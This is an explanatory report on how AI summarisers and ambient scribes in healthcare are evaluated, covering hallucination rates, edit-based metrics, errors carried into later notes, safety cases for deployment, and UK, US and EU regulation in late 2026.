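Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, evaluated IP Insights, a tool from the records company Epic that summarises patients' notes inside the record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results. Its headline is misleading because 11.79% is the share of individual statements that an automated checker flagged as hallucinations, not the share of summaries with an error.

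The checker split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements, or about 60 per summary. It flagged 11.79% of them, an average of about seven per summary. Most summaries probably had at least one flagged statement, so a clinician who read "12%" as the chance that a summary contains an error would be far too optimistic. Because the rate is per statement, it also can't be compared directly with rates per sentence, such as the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found.

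The accuracy of the 12% figure depends on how reliable the checker is. The researchers developed the checker on 30 other summaries, then tested it against doctors' judgements on 295 statements from five more. It agreed with the doctors on 96.95% of the statements and disagreed on nine. If it made errors at the same rate in the full set, the true figure would be nearer 9% if they were all false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to show which is closer.

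The tool also used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a good summary might need only a few of them, although Yesil Science calls this "cherry-picking". The figure would matter more if researchers showed that the unused notes contained facts the summaries needed, such as an allergy.

When clinicians or researchers generated a second summary for the same patient, it had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A panel's rating of one summary may therefore not apply to the version a doctor sees later.

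In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure is worrying because the tool has about seven flagged statements per summary, though Yesil Science takes the same figure as evidence of scepticism.

Hospitals cannot count on staff or patients to report such errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European hospital tested with 28 doctors and then opened to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it. Users gave less feedback after the pilot. Yuksel suggests that people report less once a tool becomes routine, though they may also have found fewer problems. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, notes that they often cannot tell that a hospital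 is using AI.

### What clinicians' edits measure

Clinicians' edits are an appealing alternative because collecting them takes no extra work. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors rated only 4.7% of the 7,545 notes written with the scribe, but the vendor could also report how much of the notes' content doctors had edited. Edits are also a common measure for drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use.

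Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing work by comparing each draft with the reply that a clinician had actually written. A language model matches the sentences of the two texts. Draft sentences without a match are expected deletions, and reply sentences without a match are expected additions. The score is:

> edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

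Suppose Mr Hale writes that he has gained another kilogram. The draft reply has five sentences: a thank-you, a comment that weight varies from day to day, an instruction to keep taking 80 mg of furosemide, an instruction to call if he gets more breathless, and a suggestion to eat less salt. The cardiologist would write four sentences, giving the same two instructions, asking whether he is breathless when lying flat, and bringing his blood test forward to tomorrow. With two matches, two additions and three deletions, edit-F1 is 4 / (4 + 2 + 3), or 0.44.

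If every edit takes equal effort, this score means that the draft saves 44% of the work of deleting all five sentences and writing four new ones. But without a draft, the cardiologist would only have to write four sentences, which is less work than the five edits needed to fix the draft. Under the equal-effort assumption, a draft saves work only if more than half of its sentences survive. Deleting is usually quicker than writing, so the real threshold is lower.

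Three small models averaged 0.16 on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, and the best method of adapting them raised this to 0.20. To find out what a good score would be, Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians reply to 40 of the messages and scored one clinician's reply as the draft for another's. This saved only about 24% of the edits, so a colleague's reply would look like a poor draft by this measure. The adapted models came close to that level.

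Low scores are not all due to personal style, however. The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information, and a missing question about breathlessness could matter. Edit-F1 gives that question the same weight as a line of thanks, so evaluators need to look at what clinicians changed as well as how much. The cardiologist might make these four changes to a scribe's note:

| Change | Reason | Scribe error? |
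|---|---|---|
| Furosemide 40 mg becomes 80 mg | She said 80 mg aloud | Yes |
| Adds the penicillin allergy | Mr Hale described it | Yes |
| Adds a potassium result | She read it on another screen | No |
| "Short of breath" becomes "SOB" | Habit | No |

Additions like the potassium result are common. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed notes from 30,000 visits that clinicians documented with an ambient scribe. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one clinical edit that the model's input did not support. Most of the authors were affiliated with Abridge, which makes a scribe. The study covered only the assessment and plan, where doctors are especially likely to add judgements they did not say aloud, so other parts of the note may have fewer such edits.

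These additions are often true, but a model trained on the edited notes can learn to invent facts, such as a potassium result that was not in the recording. Jeong and colleagues tested this with hospital summaries from 5,821 admissions. Three small models wrote drafts, and GPT-5.5 simulated a clinician's edits by revising each draft to match the summary the patient's doctor had written. Models trained on the edited summaries wrote text closer to the doctors' own, but with more unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the source.

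The simulated edits were probably heavier than those of a busy doctor, who would not rewrite a whole summary, so real edits might do less damage. The experiment still shows why a developer should not treat a signed note as the correct answer for a recording. A model could score higher on similarity to clinicians' notes by learning to guess what clinicians would add.

### Errors that carry into later notes

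Once a clinician signs a note, it becomes part of the source for the next summary. In November 2026, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested how AI-written text in a record affects other models that read it (*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*). They used records from 300 hospital admissions that predate language models, so they could control what AI text each record contained.

In their first experiment, they padded each record with AI summaries of earlier notes until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of it. For comparison, they inserted the same length of copied human text or standard template text at the same points. A model then wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

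Inserting AI summaries into the record made the resulting text worse, while the other kinds of inserted text had little effect. When inserted text made up half of the record, an LLM judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. The effect was about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model, but word overlap with the doctors' summaries fell for all seven models tested. Copied notes that an AI had only reworded did no harm, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

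AI scribes lengthen notes in some settings but not others. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports on a study that found longer notes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter after adjusting for differences between patients. Length alone is a poor warning sign, since equally long human text did little harm in the experiment.

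The second experiment concerned overstated diagnoses. A doctor may write that a cancer's return is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it, and a model may then list recurrence as a possibility the doctor is considering. Liu and colleagues imitated this by adding a possible diagnosis to a note in each record. They also made a second copy of the record, with the same AI-reworded passage but without the added diagnosis. They then counted how often the diagnosis appeared in the new summary of the first copy but not in that of the second.

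| Model reading the record | Diagnosis often found with the patient's main illness | Diagnosis rarely found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Main model, with additions by a different AI writer | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Five other models | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |

The second AI writer made shorter additions, which probably explains the lower rates. The summary almost always kept the diagnosis as "possible" and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of comparisons. The problem did not show up in the usual quality scores.

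Even a possible diagnosis can lead to a scan or a change of treatment. A doctor who co-wrote the paper reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and five seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or alter the patient's care. The researchers did not choose the cases purely at random, so these counts don't show how often unsupported diagnoses carry over into summaries in general. The experiment also covered only one round of summarising, with synthetic errors and models that hospitals can run themselves.

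An error in a note can be repeated in any later summary, because the original note stays in the record. If each summary had an independent one-in-four chance of repeating the error, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of the next four did. Suppose Mr Hale asks whether his breathlessness could be a clot, the cardiologist reassures him, and the scribe records "possible pulmonary embolism". If a later discharge summary repeats that diagnosis, only the recording of the clinic visit will show that the cardiologist had dismissed it.

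## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Suppose the GP practices in Mr Hale's town together write 10,000 consultation notes a month and have just finished piloting a scribe. Reviewers compared 500 recordings with the scribe's drafts and with the notes that GPs saved after checking them. They also reviewed 500 visits at which GPs typed their own notes. The practices now have to decide whether every GP should use the scribe.

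### A safety case for one scribe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a claim that is narrow enough to test:

> When GPs at these practices use version 4 of the scribe to draft notes of consultations with adults, in English and without an interpreter, and check each draft before saving it, fewer than 1% of the saved notes contain a serious error.

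The practices chose 1% because reviewers found a serious error in five of the 500 notes that GPs had typed themselves. The next step is to list the hazards, the evidence on each and what is still unknown. The results below are invented.

| Hazard | Evidence from the pilot | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug or dose | In 3 of 500 drafts; GPs corrected all three | Few of the visits involved rarely used drugs with similar names |
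| Missing allergy, test or safety advice | In 5 of 500 drafts; GPs missed two | Nobody knows how many omissions the reviewers also missed |
| Invented examination or advice | In 2 of 500 drafts; GPs missed one | Only 40 of the visits were by telephone |
| GPs check less carefully over time | Typical checking time fell from 50 to 35 seconds | No data after the third month |
| Worse notes for some patients | No serious errors in 20 visits by patients with speech difficulties | The true rate could still be as high as 14% |
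| The vendor changes the model | The contract requires notice | Nobody has agreed on a retest |
| An error spreads to a referral letter | None | Nobody has followed the notes further |

The practices can deal with a gap by collecting more evidence, adding a safeguard or narrowing the claim. For example, they could exclude telephone calls until reviewers have checked a few hundred of them.

Checks by a language model are not enough on their own, though they would make it cheaper to review thousands more notes. Through its AI Airlock programme, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with manufacturers to test regulatory questions on real products, including Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that an LLM judge is insufficient as the only form of assurance,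 and that automated scores can support monitoring but cannot replace calibration by clinicians.

Published studies cannot fill many of the gaps either. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of models that write reports on scans, endoscopies and other images. They judged none to be at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. They could not combine results for any outcome as planned, because no two studies had measured the same thing on compatible tasks with usable data.

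Individual results were also mixed. In one chest X-ray study, experts accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. In a brain scan study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but having the AI draft the impression increased editing time. The review did not cover scribes and excluded preprints, so it missed some of the newest work. But published error rates for scribes are just as hard to compare.

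### How many serious errors would get through

In the pilot, ten of the 500 drafts (2%) had a serious error, and GPs missed three of those ten (30%). For all the practices together, the estimate is:

> uncorrected serious errors a month = share of drafts with a serious error × share that GPs miss × notes a month = 2% × 30% × 10,000 = 60

Both percentages come from small counts. The 95% confidence interval for ten in 500 goes up to 3.6%, and the interval for three in ten goes up to 65%. Using both upper limits gives 3.6% × 65% × 10,000, or 234 errors a month.

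That figure is probably too high, because the two rates are unlikely to both be at their upper limits. Both rates came from the same 500 notes, so the practices can count the saved notes with errors directly instead of multiplying. Three of the 500 saved notes had errors, which is 0.6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 1.7%, or 12 to 174 notes a month. If the rates came from separate studies, such as a review of drafts and a test with planted errors, the practices would have to multiply them, and 234 would be a sensible worst case.

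The claim is that there would be fewer than 100 such notes a month, so the pilot does not yet support it. If the rate stayed at 0.6%, reviewers would have to check about 2,500 notes to bring the upper limit below 100. At ten minutes a note, that would take about 420 hours, roughly the time scribes could save in a month. According to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, which would be 330 to 500 hours a month here.

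The estimate depends heavily on how well GPs check. If they missed two-thirds of serious errors, as doctors did in the study of drafted replies to patients, 133 would remain each month instead of 60. The estimate also excludes errors that neither the GP nor the reviewers noticed.

### Is it enough to match clinicians?

Some people argue that a scribe is good enough for supervised use if its notes are as good as clinicians' own and save them time. NHS England says national policy directs NHS organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". The evaluation behind its campaign covered more than 17,000 patient encounters and found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, while appointments were 8.2% shorter.

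Supporters also point out that clinicians make mistakes. Some of the experts who advised the MHRA wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee that themselves. Delaying deployment also means that doctors keep spending those hours typing. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Training would help, but this argument also suits a vendor because it leaves customers to catch errors.

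Supporters of this view should accept as proof a comparison of saved notes together with a time saving that remains after checking. The pilot found serious errors in 0.6% of saved scribe notes and 1% of typed notes. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the scribe's favour to 0.7 points against it. The scribe would pass if the practices had agreed in advance to accept a serious error rate up to one point higher than that of typed notes, but not if they had set the limit at half a point.

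Others first want evidence about errors that reach patients and what happens to those patients. Healthwatch England warned in August 2026 that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes were in use across the health service in England. One had replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another had left out a consultant's instruction for a patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

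Healthwatch's July research included 44 stories from people who chose to send them in, so the stories can't be used to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch acknowledges that it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. But the stories show that some errors get past the clinician's check. One patient caught a wrong diagnosis only because they worked in healthcare. In a poll of 4,039 adults for the same research, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the text. Public support therefore depends partly on a check that clinicians may not do well.

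In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, Hassey and Gooch (2026), one of whom has stopped using a scribe, accept NHS England's figures but ask whether they measure what matters. They worry that GPs who use a scribe lose some of the clinical thinking they would do while writing the note. A blinded review could not detect this loss, because a note can be accurate even if the GP thought less carefully about the patient. Health Innovation West Midlands, which helps the NHS adopt the software, also says in *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* that its effects on cost and safety are not well understood.

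People who hold this view should accept an independent audit of saved notes, plus a randomised comparison showing no meaningful rise in outcomes such as wrong prescriptions, missed tests or unplanned hospital admissions. Some outcomes are common enough to study, though the usual objection that harm from a note is too rare does hold for deaths. These practices have 10,000 consultations a month. If 1% of consultations led to a missed test, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 7,700 consultations in each group, and somewhat more because each GP sees many patients.

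Much of the disagreement is about whether clinicians will keep checking the text. The MHRA concluded that users may look less closely at a product as it proves reliable, so human review should not count as a fixed safeguard. A good result from a three-month pilot may no longer hold after a year. Evidence that saved notes match those clinicians write themselves is enough to justify a larger trial with close supervision, but not use by every practice in a country, because even a small increase in errors would then affect many patients.

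### Testing in stages

A practice can choose an option between full use and none. McKinney and colleagues describe tiers of evidence, from retrospective tests, through silent use in live clinics, to a randomised comparison with routine care. The table adds a limited pilot and monitoring after launch.

| Stage | What happens | What a blinded panel adds | What should halt progress |
|---|---|---|---|
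| Retrospective review | The scribe drafts notes from existing recordings | Compares the drafts with clinicians' notes of the same visits | More critical errors than the agreed margin allows |
| Silent running | The scribe listens in live clinics, but GPs write their own notes and never see the drafts | Repeats the comparison with ordinary noise, accents and interruptions | A clearly higher error rate than before, or frequent failed recordings |
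| Limited pilot | A few GPs edit and save the drafts | Checks saved notes against recordings, including notes that GPs typed | GPs miss more serious errors than the safety case assumes, or checking uses up the time saved |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which GPs use the scribe | Rates saved notes without knowing which group they came from | Notes or patient outcomes that are worse by more than the margin |
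| Monitoring after launch | Every GP can use the scribe | Rates a random sample, mixed with older notes to show whether raters have become stricter | An error count above the limit, or serious harm traced to a note |

The practices should write down the rules for stopping before each stage, as with the pass mark for a blinded review. They should also name someone who can stop the project.

Silent running matters because controlled tests can overstate how well a safeguard works. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the scribe company TORTUS describes its own tests of a filter that removes hallucinated text. The filter cut the share of text outside the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real consultations. A second safeguard, which blocks users' attempts to misdirect the model, worked in virtual tests but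 had little effect in practice because real users rarely made such attempts.

Even with these safeguards, about 20% of real notes contained some text that may have been outside the intended purpose, down from 39% without them. The company's precision score in real use was high, at 0.989, but it doesn't measure how many notes a GP would need to correct.

Monitoring also needs more than a small monthly sample. If 0.6% of saved notes have a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 55% chance of containing none. If the rate doubled, the chance would still be 30%. The practices can combine several months of results and track errors in the drafts, where they are more common. Participants in the MHRA's workshops suggested review time and the extent of edits as indirect signs of how carefully clinicians check the drafts. For example, a GP who starts saving long notes after five seconds is probably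 not reading them.

### When to test again

A model update can suddenly change the error rate, even if the vendor describes the update as minor. The MHRA found that the type of technical change does not by itself show how important it is for safety. For example, removing the step in which a GP confirms the note would make the scribe much more dangerous without changing the model.

Safe Summarisation sets out a plan for changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change has its own evidence requirements and needs human approval, and a change that fails its checks cannot go ahead. GP practices could do something similar by keeping 200 recordings, with patients' permission, and a list of the facts each note needs. Whenever the vendor announces an update, the old and new versions would both draft notes from these recordings, and a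 panel would compare the notes without knowing which version wrote them.

Each new site needs its own test because accents, room noise, templates and abbreviations differ between sites. A scribe built for another country may also get British drug names and referral routes wrong. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026) describes a review's call for more research on tools used outside the health system they were built for.

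Patients told Healthwatch they feared that notes would be less accurate for people with a speech or communication difference, a regional accent or a first language other than English. An overall error rate can hide this. If 5% of visits use an interpreter and 10% of drafts from those visits have a serious error, compared with 1.6% of drafts from all other visits, the overall rate is about 2%. Each new language therefore needs its own test with reviewers who speak it, and the safety claim should not cover any group with too few visits for a useful estimate.

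### What regulators and health systems require in late 2026

In Great Britain, whether a scribe is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do and claims it does. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, gives nine examples. Software is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter or discharge summary, or suggests codes for conditions someone named aloud, with a clinician reviewing the result. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests on its own.

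Two of the examples describe scribes with identical functions, but one is a medical device only because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes." Device status therefore doesn't indicate how accurate a scribe's notes are. Makers can self-certify devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, while Class IIa and above require certification by an outside body. According to Stanciuc's article, none of the scribes in use is regulated as a medical device. That is too sweeping, because TORTUS is a self-certified Class I device.

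A letter to NHS leaders from NHS England and the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), was issued on the same day. It tells boards to make sure that:

- users review and approve the text before anyone relies on it for care
- staff receive training on the software's limitations
- staff know how to report incidents
- somebody monitors risks and benefits after launch
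- contracts give the organisation rights to audit the product and manage changes, including when the AI model is updated.

The letter does not set a maximum error rate. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers but leaves all assurance and decisions to local organisations. Being on an official list is weak evidence of accuracy. In Ontario, the auditor general found that most scribes approved for doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes, according to OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). The audit relied on tests that used only two simulated consultations, as Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports, so it cannot show how common such errors are in clinics.

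British rules may become stricter. On 10 September, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisation for new AI models, similar to learner plates for drivers, and continuous monitoring of AI medical devices. The government and the regulator are due to respond formally at a later date (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The monitoring proposals concern medical devices, so they might not cover a scribe that only summarises.

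In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the law in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Among other criteria, excluded software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA also intends not to enforce device rules on some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define.

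The regulatory status of documentation tools is less clear. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance includes an example of a documentation tool but does not address the wider range now in use. Makers still have to work out whether each function counts as decision support, administrative support or a device. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with a proposed matrix for rating their risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) says it is unclear how the matrix relates to the existing device classes. The FDA is seeking comments on the discussion paper, which imposes no new requirements. The agency also asks whether systems that take several steps on their own, with fewer chances for human review, need extra evaluation, according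 to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies in member states and in Northern Ireland. Like Great Britain's rules, it defines a device by its intended medical purpose, but the MHRA notes that the two sets of rules classify devices differently. Under Rule 11 of the EU regulation as adopted in 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. A scribe that suggests diagnoses could therefore need outside certification in Belfast even if its maker could self-certify it in Birmingham. A certificate for one market does not settle the product's status in another, and Mr Hale's GP could not learn from either certificate how often the scribe leaves out an allergy.
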